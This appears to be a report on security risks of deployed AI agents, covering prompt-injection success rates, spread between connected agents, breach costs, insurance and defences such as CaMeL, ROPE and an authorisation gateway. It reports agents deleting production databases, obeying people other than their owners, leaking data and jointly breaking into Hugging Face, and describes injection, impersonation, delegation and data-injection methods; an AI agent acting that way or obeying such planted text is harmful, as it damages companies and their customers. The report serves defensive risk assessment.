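Human attackers are a harder challenge. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, analysed a public competition to hijack agents. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time. The competition also tested whether attackers could hide the hijacking from the user. If they can, incident records may be missing thefts of this kind.

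The rate also depends on what the agent does. Opus 4.6, which often failed in the graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company that connects a well-tested coding assistant to a web browser can't assume that its earlier attack success rate still applies.

### When one agent reads another's output

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One might read incoming email, another look up customer records and a third write replies. Together they meet all three conditions, though none does alone. If the first agent passes on instructions hidden in an email, the second can fetch the data and the third can send it out.

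Checking agents one at a time therefore underestimates the risk. In the earlier case, each agent has a 50% chance of meeting each condition, so 12.5% of single agents meet all three. In a group of three independent agents, the chance that at least one meets a given condition is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance that the agents meet all three conditions between them is 0.875³, or 67%. This assumes that instructions and data pass freely among the agents, which a company can prevent.

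An agent that receives a message from another agent has no reliable way to tell whether it is free of malicious instructions, because it arrives as ordinary text. The receiving agent may even treat the message as more trustworthy than an email from an outsider. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes a Cisco report on how attackers can exploit this trust, for instance by impersonating another agent. In its example, a compromised research agent hides instructions in a report, and a financial agent makes trades because of them. The example seems to be an illustration, not a recorded incident.

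Delegation can also give an attacker permissions that the first agent never had. Suppose the email agent can't issue refunds but can ask a payments agent to do so. If the payments agent checks only that the request came from another internal agent, anyone who controls the email agent can obtain refunds. The payments agent would need to check which person started the request and what that person is allowed to do, but this information is often lost when one agent passes a request to another.

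Ordinary mistakes can spread between agents in the same way. If a research agent misreads a supplier's bank details, a payments agent may send money to the wrong account, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of the Opus 5 system card. The review cited internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study settings with several agents.

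Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner (2025), warns that people can't keep up with errors and malicious activity when agents exchange messages quickly. In Salt's survey, 77% of respondents said that their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and APIs in sequences that no single team designed in advance. Because the question covers tools as well as agents, the figure overstates how many companies have agents that communicate with one another.

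### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of people that each patient infects. The equivalent for agents is

R = contacts per agent × chance of passing the compromise to each contact

where a contact is another agent that reads the first agent's output. With four contacts and a 15% chance for each, R is 0.6. The first agent compromises 0.6 others on average, those compromise 0.36 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is

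1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is 2.5 agents when R is 0.6. With eight contacts R is 1.2, and spread can sustain itself because each compromised agent more than replaces itself. It still needn't take off. If every agent has eight new contacts, the compromise dies out by chance about 65% of the time. In a large company where agents exchange messages at random, a compromise that does take hold would eventually reach about a third of them.

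The 15% is an assumption, since there are no published measurements of how often one production agent compromises another. Success rates from the injection tests give a rough idea of what might be realistic:

| Chance of passing it on | Basis | R with four contacts | R with eight contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2.0% | Claude Opus 5, within 15 attempts | 0.08 | 0.16 |
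| 3.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 7.5% | Claude Opus 5, in the one scenario that broke | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 15% | Assumption | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, within 15 attempts | 0.80 | 1.60 |

An injection would soon stop spreading among agents that run on a robust model and rarely write to each other, but it could keep spreading among agents that run on a weaker model and exchange many messages. The test rates may overstate the spread, because an injection that spreads must also get the agent to copy it. They may understate it if agents trust each other more than they trust outside text.

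Companies often run many agents on the same model, which increases the risk because an injection that has fooled one agent is more likely than an average injection to fool the next. The unevenness in Anthropic's tests made a first success less likely, but it makes further spread more likely after that success, as the 7.5% row shows.

The average number of contacts can also understate the risk. Suppose 90 agents have two contacts each and 10 coordinating agents have 22 each. The average is four, so the simple formula gives an R of 0.6. But 55% of all links lead to a coordinating agent, so a compromise that spreads along links reaches those agents disproportionately often. A newly compromised agent has 12 contacts on average, not counting the one that compromised it. With a 15% chance of compromising each contact, R is 1.8 and the compromise can sustain itself.

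### Experiments and cases

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known experiment with agents that can affect each other. According to Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead autonomous agents that had lasting memory, email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. *Agents of Chaos* documents 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive data, or passed unsafe behaviour to other agents. This shows that unsafe behaviour can spread between agents outside a simplified simulation, but the 11 cases were chosen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would spread in a company.

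Kodathala classifies seven of the 11 cases as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent trusted a message, document or other agent that it should not have. Kodathala has designed a system to prevent such failures, so someone independent should check the classification. Kodathala also built eight attack scenarios from the cases and tried them on 15 models. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Eight scenarios are too few for a precise ranking, but the range suggests that a 15% chance of passing on a compromise is plausible for weaker models.

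OpenAI's testers found injections that copy themselves, according to Cross. In simulated environments, some made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it. Cross gives no rate of spread, so the finding doesn't show whether R would be above or below one.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face together. The incident shows that agents can lead each other to take harmful actions, but because these agents were not in production, it doesn't show how often this would happen among a company's working agents.

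There is also some evidence that agents leak data to each other without an attack. Recorded Future says agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, disclosed potentially sensitive information about their users, including names, hobbies and details of their computers. Few companies would put a customer-support agent on a social network, but those that let their agents talk to a supplier's agents could face the same problem.

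### Do connected agents cause much of the harm?

The records so far suggest that wider data access and communication between agents don't change the risk. The most common causes of real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue were wrong targets and high-impact steps taken without permission, and a single agent can make either mistake. If agents compromised each other easily, there should be more public cases, because many companies already link their agents.

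Poor tracing weakens this argument. In Salt's survey, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently follow an agent's actions from instruction to outcome across all their agents. If an email agent passes an injected instruction to a payments agent and money disappears, an investigator may record the incident as a failure of the payments agent alone.

Gartner also expects simpler agents to cause more of the damage. In its report *Predicts 2026* (D'Hoinne, 2025), it predicts that through 2027, abuse of "task-driven" agents, broadly those that each do a particular task, will cost four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems. Gartner doesn't explain in the public summary how it arrived at this number.

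The prediction compares total costs, so even if it is right, a multi-agent system isn't necessarily safer than a task-driven agent. Task-driven agents are probably far more common. Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%, and it placed collaboration among agents at a later stage. If companies ran ten task-driven agents for every multi-agent system, and abuse of task-driven agents cost four times as much in total, abuse would cost 2.5 times as much per multi-agent system as per task-driven agent. If the ratio were four to one, the cost per system would be the same.

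An experiment could measure the effect of communication directly. Researchers would give two groups of agents the same tasks, models, data and hostile text, but let only one group exchange messages, then compare how often each group caused harm. To estimate R, they would also count how many agents each compromised agent compromised in turn, and repeat the count with different models and numbers of contacts.

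Companies would also have to record where each agent's input came from, so that investigators could count how many agents each real compromise reached. If the average is m agents, and each compromise ran its course before anyone stopped it, then R is about 1 − 1/m. In the four-contact example, fifty fully traced incidents would give a margin of error of roughly 0.8 agents, which is small enough to tell an average of 2.5 from an average of one.

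## How severe are the breaches, and how bad can they get?

The best-known estimate of the average cost of a breach is $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Most incidents with AI systems probably cost far less, and a few could cost far more. Rare, very expensive breaches make up much of the total loss, so a security team has to estimate the worst cases as well as the ordinary ones. There is little public data on losses from AI systems alone, so most estimates have to use data on breaches in general.

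### What IBM's averages measure

According to IBM, breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, and those involving model inversion cost an average of $6.07 million. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct sensitive training data. If a company trained its support model on old customer emails, an attacker might get the model to reproduce parts of them without accessing the company's database. The $6 million in IBM's headline is the average for AI-enabled attacks, not for attacks on AI systems.

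Ponemon estimates these costs from interviews. IBM explained in its 2025 edition that people at each breached organisation mark a point on a number line for each category of cost, and estimate indirect costs separately. The categories cover detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, helping victims and paying fines, and lost business. Lost business is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how many customers would have stayed without the breach. Lost business, detection and investigation together make up about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

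The figures for attacks on AI may rest on few cases. In the 2025 study, 17% of the organisations with an AI breach, or about 13, reported prompt injection, and about 19 reported model inversion. AI-related breaches rose to 21% of the total in 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which comes to about 126 organisations. If prompt injection's share stayed at 17%, its $5.89 million average covers about 21 breaches. One breach costing $24 million would produce that average if the other 20 cost $4.99 million each.

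The mix of countries could also explain the difference. An American breach cost $11.5 million on average, and American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If their share was the same in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. A group of 21 with five American organisations instead of two would then average about $5.9 million, even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost.

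IBM also singled out prompt injection and model inversion because they were the most expensive types of attack on AI. With groups this small, at least one type would probably come out well above average by chance. In 2025, breaches that targeted AI cost $4.46 million, almost exactly the overall average. The evidence that attacks on AI cost more than other breaches is therefore weak. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM's researchers argue that they might cost more because companies have to repair trust and governance as well as software. This is plausible, since a company can replace a faulty plug-in, but if its support agent has obeyed a stranger's email, it may have to suspend the agent and work out what else the agent did.

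Even if the averages are accurate, they overstate the cost of a typical incident. Ponemon excludes very small breaches, such as a support agent sending one customer's order history to another, and a few expensive cases pull the mean above the median. Ponemon also excludes very large breaches, so its figures are no better a guide to the worst case.

### Why the UK figures are so much lower

In the UK government's survey, businesses estimated the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack of the year. The median estimate was £0, and only one in twenty exceeded £4,000. For medium and large businesses, the median was £30, and one in twenty exceeded £10,000. IBM's average is hundreds of times the largest of these figures.

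Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The UK figures include phishing attempts, and 19% of the affected businesses reported any negative outcome. But phishing doesn't explain the whole gap, because the median cost of cyber crimes other than phishing was £250, and 90% of them cost £5,000 or less. Most UK businesses are also very small, and some respondents may have left out the cost of staff time.

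DSIT warns that extreme costs are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. Its figures therefore give a reasonable idea of what a typical incident costs a typical business, but they are a poor guide to how much a large company could lose if an AI agent exposed its customer database.

### A few breaches cause most of the losses

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), produced by the research firm Cyentia Institute and sponsored by CISA, provides better evidence on the extremes. It analysed losses made public through company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the mean $14 million and the 95th percentile $32 million. The median is far below IBM's average and the mean is nearly three times that average, as one would expect if Ponemon leaves out both the smallest and the largest breaches.

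Cheap incidents often stay private, so the true median is probably lower than $603,000. But Cyentia's figures mostly cover direct costs, such as legal settlements and incident response, and often miss losses that are harder to measure, such as damage to reputation.

Cyber losses vary so widely partly because the factors behind them multiply. The cost of a leak depends on how many customers it affects, how much each one costs the company, and how long the leak continues. If each of three factors can vary tenfold, the loss can vary a thousandfold. The logarithm of the loss is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. A loss whose logarithm is normally distributed has a lognormal distribution. With median m and a standard deviation σ for the logarithm,

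mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile = m × e^(1.645σ)

Suppose the median incident at a company costs $200,000 and σ is 1.5. The mean is $200,000 × e^1.125, or about $616,000, and the 95th percentile is about $2.4 million. About 77% of incidents cost less than the mean, and the most expensive 5% account for 44% of all losses. A company that has had three incidents has a 46% chance that all three cost less than the mean, so it could easily underestimate its risk if it relies on its own records.

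The choice of σ matters a great deal, and 1.5 may be too low. Cyentia's median and 95th percentile imply a σ of about 2.4. With the same median of $200,000, the results would be:

| σ | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Share of losses from the costliest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $616,000 | $2.4 million | $6.6 million | 44% |
| 2.0 | $1.5 million | $5.4 million | $21 million | 64% |
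| 2.4 | $3.6 million | $10.4 million | $53 million | 77% |

Some of the spread in Cyentia's data comes from combining small firms with very large ones. Cyentia also gives separate figures by annual revenue, from which one can calculate σ for each group:

| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 2.0 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | 2.0 |
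| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 2.1 |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | 2.9 |

A company with less than $1 billion in revenue could therefore start with a σ of about 2. If it expects 0.43 incidents a year, as in the earlier example of updating a forecast, and a median cost of $200,000 per incident, its expected annual loss is about $630,000. With a σ of 1.5, it would be $264,000. Multiplying the frequency by the median instead of the mean would give only $86,000, a serious underestimate in either case.

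The lognormal is an approximation, and it understates the largest losses. Fitted to Cyentia's overall median and 95th percentile, it predicts a mean of about $11 million, but the actual mean was $14 million. The ten-year figures may also be out of date. Cyentia estimates that the median loss, adjusted for inflation, rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. In 2024 the worst 5% of incidents cost their victims more than a year's revenue.

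### Disclosure, destruction, fraud and outage

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 61% of respondents with agent-related incidents reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, according to The Paypers. The categories overlap, and the figures don't show how large the harms were. All of these respondents reported a material impact on the business, but about two-thirds did not report a financial loss. Either they didn't count the cost of staff time and investigation, or "material" included fairly minor problems.

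Other surveys found financial losses less often. In IBM's 2025 study, 23% of organisations with a security incident involving their AI reported a financial loss. In the UK survey, 5% of businesses with a breach or attack of any kind said it had cost them revenue or share value.

The costs of an incident depend on the kind of harm. If an agent discloses customer records, the company may have to investigate, notify the customers and pay fines or damages. In IBM's 2025 study, 32% of breaches led to a fine, and about half of the fines were above $100,000. Lawsuits can add to these costs, and according to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), class actions now often follow within days of a breach. A disclosure can also keep causing harm after the company has fixed the flaw, because the company can't retrieve the data.

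The cost of deleted data depends mostly on whether the backups survive. SaaStr restored the database that Replit's agent deleted, but an agent that can also delete the backups, as at PocketOS, can turn a few hours of repair into a permanent loss. An outage costs roughly the revenue lost per hour multiplied by its length, plus whatever the company owes its customers. The direct loss from fraudulent transactions is the money sent minus the money recovered. Small payments can add up to a large loss. If someone gets a payments agent to send $5,000 200 times before anybody notices, the loss is $1 million before any recovery.

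In Cyentia's data, losses vary widely by type of incident. For 2024, it estimates a median loss of $6,900 for accidental disclosure and misuse by insiders ($1.6 million at the 90th percentile), $1.3 million for system intrusion ($7.4 million) and $3.2 million for ransomware ($27.6 million). An agent that shows an employee the wrong file probably belongs with accidental disclosures, where most losses are small. An attacker who uses an agent to get into the company's other systems could cause losses closer to those from intrusions or ransomware. These comparisons are a judgement, because Cyentia has no separate category for AI agents.

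### When one supplier's failure hits hundreds of customers

Losses are correlated when a single failure causes them at many companies at once. In August 2025 this happened to customers of Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for talking to potential customers, to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a password.

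Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for customers' accounts, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

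The number of victims is uncertain. Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company was aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen more than 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025). Google's figure is the best available, because Salesforce had a reason to understate the number and ShinyHunters had a reason to exaggerate it, but it counts organisations that may have been affected, not confirmed thefts. Companies that confirmed access to their Salesforce data include Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, PagerDuty, Tanium and SpyCloud, according to Help Net Security's *Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks,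 SpyCloud among the affected by Salesloft breach*.

None of these accounts describes anyone tricking Drift's model. The attackers used Drift's connections, much as they could have used any other software's. It was still a breach of production AI systems, because the tokens linked an AI product to its users' data. A customer could have lost data even if its own network was perfectly secure.

The number of records is not a reliable basis for calculating the total cost. IBM's 2025 average for a customer record was $160, which would put the cost of 1.5 billion records at $240 billion. IBM warns against using its figures this way, because every breach in its study involved fewer than 114,000 records. Many of the 700 may have lost little. The confirmed victims said that the attackers had only limited access to their Salesforce data, and when the theft became public, Google's investigators hadn't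 seen anyone use the stolen passwords and keys.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest cyber incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The median cost of such extreme incidents was $90 million, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*. These were the largest cases on record, and they happened before companies used AI agents widely, so the $90 million figure indicates how bad such an incident can get but doesn't forecast the cost of the next one.

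### What insurance claims can show

Correlated losses are especially dangerous for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $600,000 loss in a year. It will pay an average of $6 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay no more than 18 claims, or about $11 million, in 99 years out of 100. But if all the companies rely on one supplier and suffer the loss together, the insurer will typically pay nothing in 99 years and $600 million in the other. To stay solvent, it would have to charge more, cap its payments for any one supplier's failure, or exclude such failures.

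Insurance claims are useful evidence on severity because insurers normally check a loss before paying for it. NetDiligence (2025) analysed 10,402 cyber claims and found that the main causes of loss were ransomware and business email compromise, in which criminals use a company's email to commit fraud. Its financial analysis covered only the 9,171 claims that cost at least $1,000. Three-quarters of the UK businesses in DSIT's survey put the cost of their worst breach at £200 or less, so most of their incidents would have been too small to include. Claims data therefore overstates the typical loss, as IBM's study does.

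Claims also cover only companies with insurance. In the UK, 47% of businesses have some form of cyber cover, and Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) describes worldwide uptake as relatively low. It forecasts that the market will more than double to nearly $30 billion by the end of the decade. Even insured losses from AI systems may be hard to identify. If an attacker hijacks an AI payments agent through an email, the insurer could reasonably record the claim as payment fraud.

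These figures don't show how insurers price, limit or exclude losses from AI systems in 2026, so a company needs to check its own policy's wording against specific cases to see whether it would pay. A policy that covers only unauthorised access by an outsider might not pay when the company's own agent deletes a database, and one that covers fraud might not pay when an agent with valid permission sends money to the wrong account. If the policy has a lower limit for failures at suppliers, a theft like the one through Drift could cost far more than the insurer would reimburse.

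## How much does restricting access reduce the risk?

In tests, the strongest access restrictions cut the share of prompt injections that succeeded from about a fifth to between 0.5% and 5%. But the restrictions also made agents fail at between a tenth and more than half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for breaches of production AI systems. People usually quote instead the figure that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, but this doesn't show how much such controls help.

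### Restricting a support agent

The customer-support agent described earlier reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. A company in a hurry might let it log in with a support manager's account. The agent would then have too much access, and nobody could tell from the logs whether the agent or the manager had taken a given action.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account. The company can then set the agent's permissions separately and shut it off without locking out the manager, although a separate account doesn't stop any attack by itself. ComplexDiscovery reports that only 46% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study said they secured non-human identities, such as agents' accounts, in their AI workflows.

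Least privilege means giving that account only the permissions its task requires. The support agent has to read orders, but it never has to delete them or open the payroll. A stricter version also limits the lookup tool to the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. An attacker who emails a delivery question and adds a line requesting someone else's address can then get, at most, their own order history. This requires the company to know who the customer is. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the lookup should depend on a login.

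Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen password or token. They do nothing against prompt injection, because the agent's credential is valid when the hostile email arrives. They would have helped more in the Salesloft Drift theft, in which intruders used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired within an hour would have been nearly useless to the intruders unless they could also renew them.

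Separating test data from live data mainly prevents failures that don't involve an attacker. A developer who changes the support agent's instructions can test the new version on invented customers, using credentials that don't open the live database. If the agent then deletes every order, no real orders are lost. Replit began separating test and live data after its agent deleted SaaStr's records.

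A limit on outgoing destinations might let the agent reply only to the address on the customer's account and block it from loading anything from unknown websites. This helps when an attacker plants instructions somewhere other than an email, such as in a product review that the agent reads while helping another customer. The agent can access that customer's data but can't send it to the attacker. However, data can still leak through an approved destination, as it did through a Microsoft address in the EchoLeak demonstration.

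In October 2025, Meta proposed a more general rule, the "Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision. These are the three conditions for data theft, except that Meta's third property also includes changes that send nothing outside.

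A company could apply the rule to the support agent by replacing emails with a multiple-choice form, so that the agent reads no text from strangers. It could disconnect the order database and let the agent answer only general questions, or let the agent draft replies for an employee to send. Restricting lookups to the logged-in customer's records is a good compromise, because the agent can still do its main job but can't reach anyone else's data.

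Like the three conditions, the rule doesn't cover every kind of harm. Replit's agent complied with it while deleting the database.

### Designs that track where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how data moves between them. It divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a privileged model writes the agent's plan as a Python program, while a quarantined model processes untrusted data and can't influence the plan. With the support agent, it would work like this:

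1. The company's instruction is to answer the delivery question in a particular ticket.
2. The privileged model, which never sees the email, writes a program that reads the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends the customer the delivery date.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number. It has no tools, so a hidden command to send out the customer database has no effect.
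4. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The program would then run as planned, but with the wrong order. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The label on the other customer's order permits only that customer to read it, so the policy for outgoing email blocks the program from sending the details to the attacker.

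Later designs extend or simplify this one. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts CaMeL to several agents, where text planted in a database can reach both the agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work. Progent drops the two models and restricts an agent to the tool calls the user's request implies. ROPE permits a sensitive value, such as the payee of a transfer, only if it can trace the value to the user. DRIFT combines a plan with a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the task.

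### Protection and lost usefulness

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested these defences against two kinds of attack. The fixed attack used the same handwritten text every time. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, seeing only how often earlier versions had succeeded. Combining the results for banking, workplace chat and travel gives these totals for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, based on 389 attack cases and 57 ordinary tasks:

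| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89% |
| Progent | 2.8% | 4.6% | 79% |
| DRIFT | 1.3% | 2.8% | 60% |
| ROPE | 1.5% | 1.5% | 74% |
| CaMeL | 0.8% | 0.5% | 39% |

All four defences stopped most attacks, and CaMeL also held up well on the other models, where at most about 2% of attacks succeeded. But it also prevented the most legitimate work. If the support agent handled 1,000 tickets a day and the same percentages applied, staff would have to handle about 160 more tickets under ROPE and about 510 more under CaMeL. ROPE looks like the better compromise for many companies, but its results need independent confirmation because several of the *AutoDojo* researchers also designed ROPE, and some of them designed DRIFT.

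*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness under CaMeL as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues' results give this some support. GPT-4o-mini completed 26% of the tasks under CaMeL, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 53%. All five models in the main tests were the smaller, cheaper versions of their families, so a company that uses a frontier model might lose less usefulness.

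Access restrictions interfere more with open-ended tasks. On a second set of tasks, in coding, shopping and everyday assistance, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. ROPE had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering its completion rate from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma and colleagues give no results for CaMeL on these tasks.

One reason is that some requests don't specify what the agent should do. If a user asks an agent to carry out everything on a to-do list, the list determines the actions, and an attacker may have written part of it. Adaptive attacks on the undefended DeepSeek model succeeded in 41.7% of cases when requests left the action open, compared with 11.0% when requests specified everything. The 41.7% figure is based on only 24 cases, but other undefended models showed a similar gap. Progent and DRIFT often respond to such requests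 by allowing only tools that read data, which stops both the attack and the task.

"Deal with whatever the customer asks" is an instruction of this kind. A company could avoid much of the problem by having customers choose a ticket type before the agent starts. For a delivery question, the agent could then look up one order and send one reply. For a return, it could issue a shipping label but not a refund.

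Even a well-protected agent can act on false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker's text imitates the punctuation or markers that separate pieces of data, so the model reads the wrong value. These attacks don't give the agent any new instructions. For example, a customer's email might contain what looks like a second ticket, with a different name and order number.

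Without a defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded. CaMeL's two-model design without any policies cut this to 25.0%, and adding the usual policies cut it only to 23.1%. A strict version stopped every attack. It also tracked indirect influence, such as an email that determines whether the agent pays a refund without supplying the amount. But somebody has to write policies that cover every harmful flow, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* acknowledges that this is much harder in a real company than in a test. Simpler checks on tool use had the same weakness in the ROGUE-AI replications.

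### Authorisation outside the agent

Access rules are of little use if the agent can change or bypass them. Kodathala argues that most defences run in the same process as the agent, or at least in an environment that an attacker can influence through the model. Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, moves the access decision to a gateway on a separate machine, and the agent has no password for it.

A customer's message reaches the gateway with a digital signature, which the gateway verifies before linking the session to that customer. To look up an order, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks whether the customer's role permits the tool, whether the details of the request are acceptable, and whether the agent has exceeded a rate limit. The gateway adds the key for the order system only if the request passes these checks, and the agent never receives the key. The checks take at most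 0.03 milliseconds.

With the gateway in place, none of the attacks that Kodathala tried on 15 models got through, but Kodathala acknowledges that this was certain because the gateway's policy denied the dangerous tools to the person making the request. A banking test was closer to real use. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees and blocked all seven calls that the attacker wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had fully succeeded without the gateway either, so this test is better evidence that the gateway disrupts ordinary tasks than that it prevents attacks.

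Verifying identity seems to add protection. The full design blocked all nine reconstructed incidents, while rules that checked the details of a request but not the requester's identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. A support agent faces the same problem with a change of delivery address, which is fine from the customer but dangerous from anyone else. Kodathala rebuilt the weaker design for this comparison, so the results don't measure how well any rival product works.

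A gateway only controls requests that pass through it. In tests with two agent programs that had kept their own file, web and command tools, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. A company therefore has to remove the duplicate tools, block the agent's other routes to the network, or keep all the keys on the gateway so that the other tools can't access anything valuable. If a customer's own session reads a poisoned product review, the injected instructions run with that customer's authority. Signatures can't prevent this, and only the limits on details and rates still apply.

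### What the 92% figure shows

None of these experiments measures whether companies with access restrictions suffer fewer breaches, though IBM's study appears to. *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports IBM's finding that 92% of organisations with an incident involving an AI model or application lacked role-based access, multifactor authentication and similar controls, down from 97% the year before. The press often repeats the 92% figure without a comparison group, as in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026).

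The 92% means little without the share among organisations that had no AI breach. If 92% of those also lacked proper controls, the controls would make no visible difference. IBM doesn't give that share, but it does say that 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, and that roughly one in five had an AI breach. Combining the three figures gives

share with an AI breach, without controls = (0.92 × 0.20) / 0.60 ≈ 31%

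share with an AI breach, with controls = (0.08 × 0.20) / 0.40 = 4%

Organisations without controls therefore look nearly eight times as likely to have had an AI breach. The breach share cancels out, so the ratio would be the same at 10% or 30%. IBM seems to read its figures causally. According to IBM's report, as quoted in ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, the low use of controls leads predictably to "expanded attack paths" and "higher financial impact". IBM also sells identity management for AI agents and advertises it next to the findings on its report page.

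The biggest problem is that the two percentages measure different things. Of the organisations that had an AI breach, 92% lacked *proper* access controls, while 40% of all organisations used access controls of any quality. An organisation with weak controls could count in both groups. Out of 1,000 organisations, 200 would have had an AI breach, and 184 of those would have lacked proper controls. If 64 of the 184 had some controls that they considered inadequate, the AI breach rate would be 20% both with and without controls.

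Hindsight makes such overlap likely. Suppose two companies give their support agents the same badly configured permissions. The company whose agent leaked customer records will probably say it lacked proper controls. The other has had no reason to look closely and may say it uses access controls.

A company that limits its agents' access probably also fixes software flaws faster and trains its staff better, so it might have fewer AI breaches even if the access limits did nothing. This general carefulness is unlikely to explain the whole ratio. By a standard result in epidemiology, it could explain all of it only if careless companies had at least 7.7 times the AI breach risk of careful ones, and carelessness were at least 7.7 times as common among companies without controls as among those with them. But it could explain part of the ratio, and the mismatch between the questions could explain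 the rest. On the other hand, companies that hardly use AI have little reason to protect it and little chance of an AI breach, which could make going without controls look safer than it is.

The ratio also depends on very few organisations. In a sample of 602, about 126 had an AI breach, and about ten of those (8%) had judged their controls adequate. If five more had done so, the ratio would fall from nearly 8 to about 5. All 602 had suffered some kind of data breach, so the figures can't show whether controls kept other companies from being breached at all.

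IBM's cost analysis suggests a much smaller benefit, though it measures how severe breaches are, not how often they happen. ComplexDiscovery reports that identity and access management was associated with breaches costing $225,622 less, or about 4.5% of the average. This is also a correlation. Access restrictions probably prevent some AI breaches, because the tests show how they stop attacks, but a security team shouldn't assume an eightfold reduction when it sets its budget.

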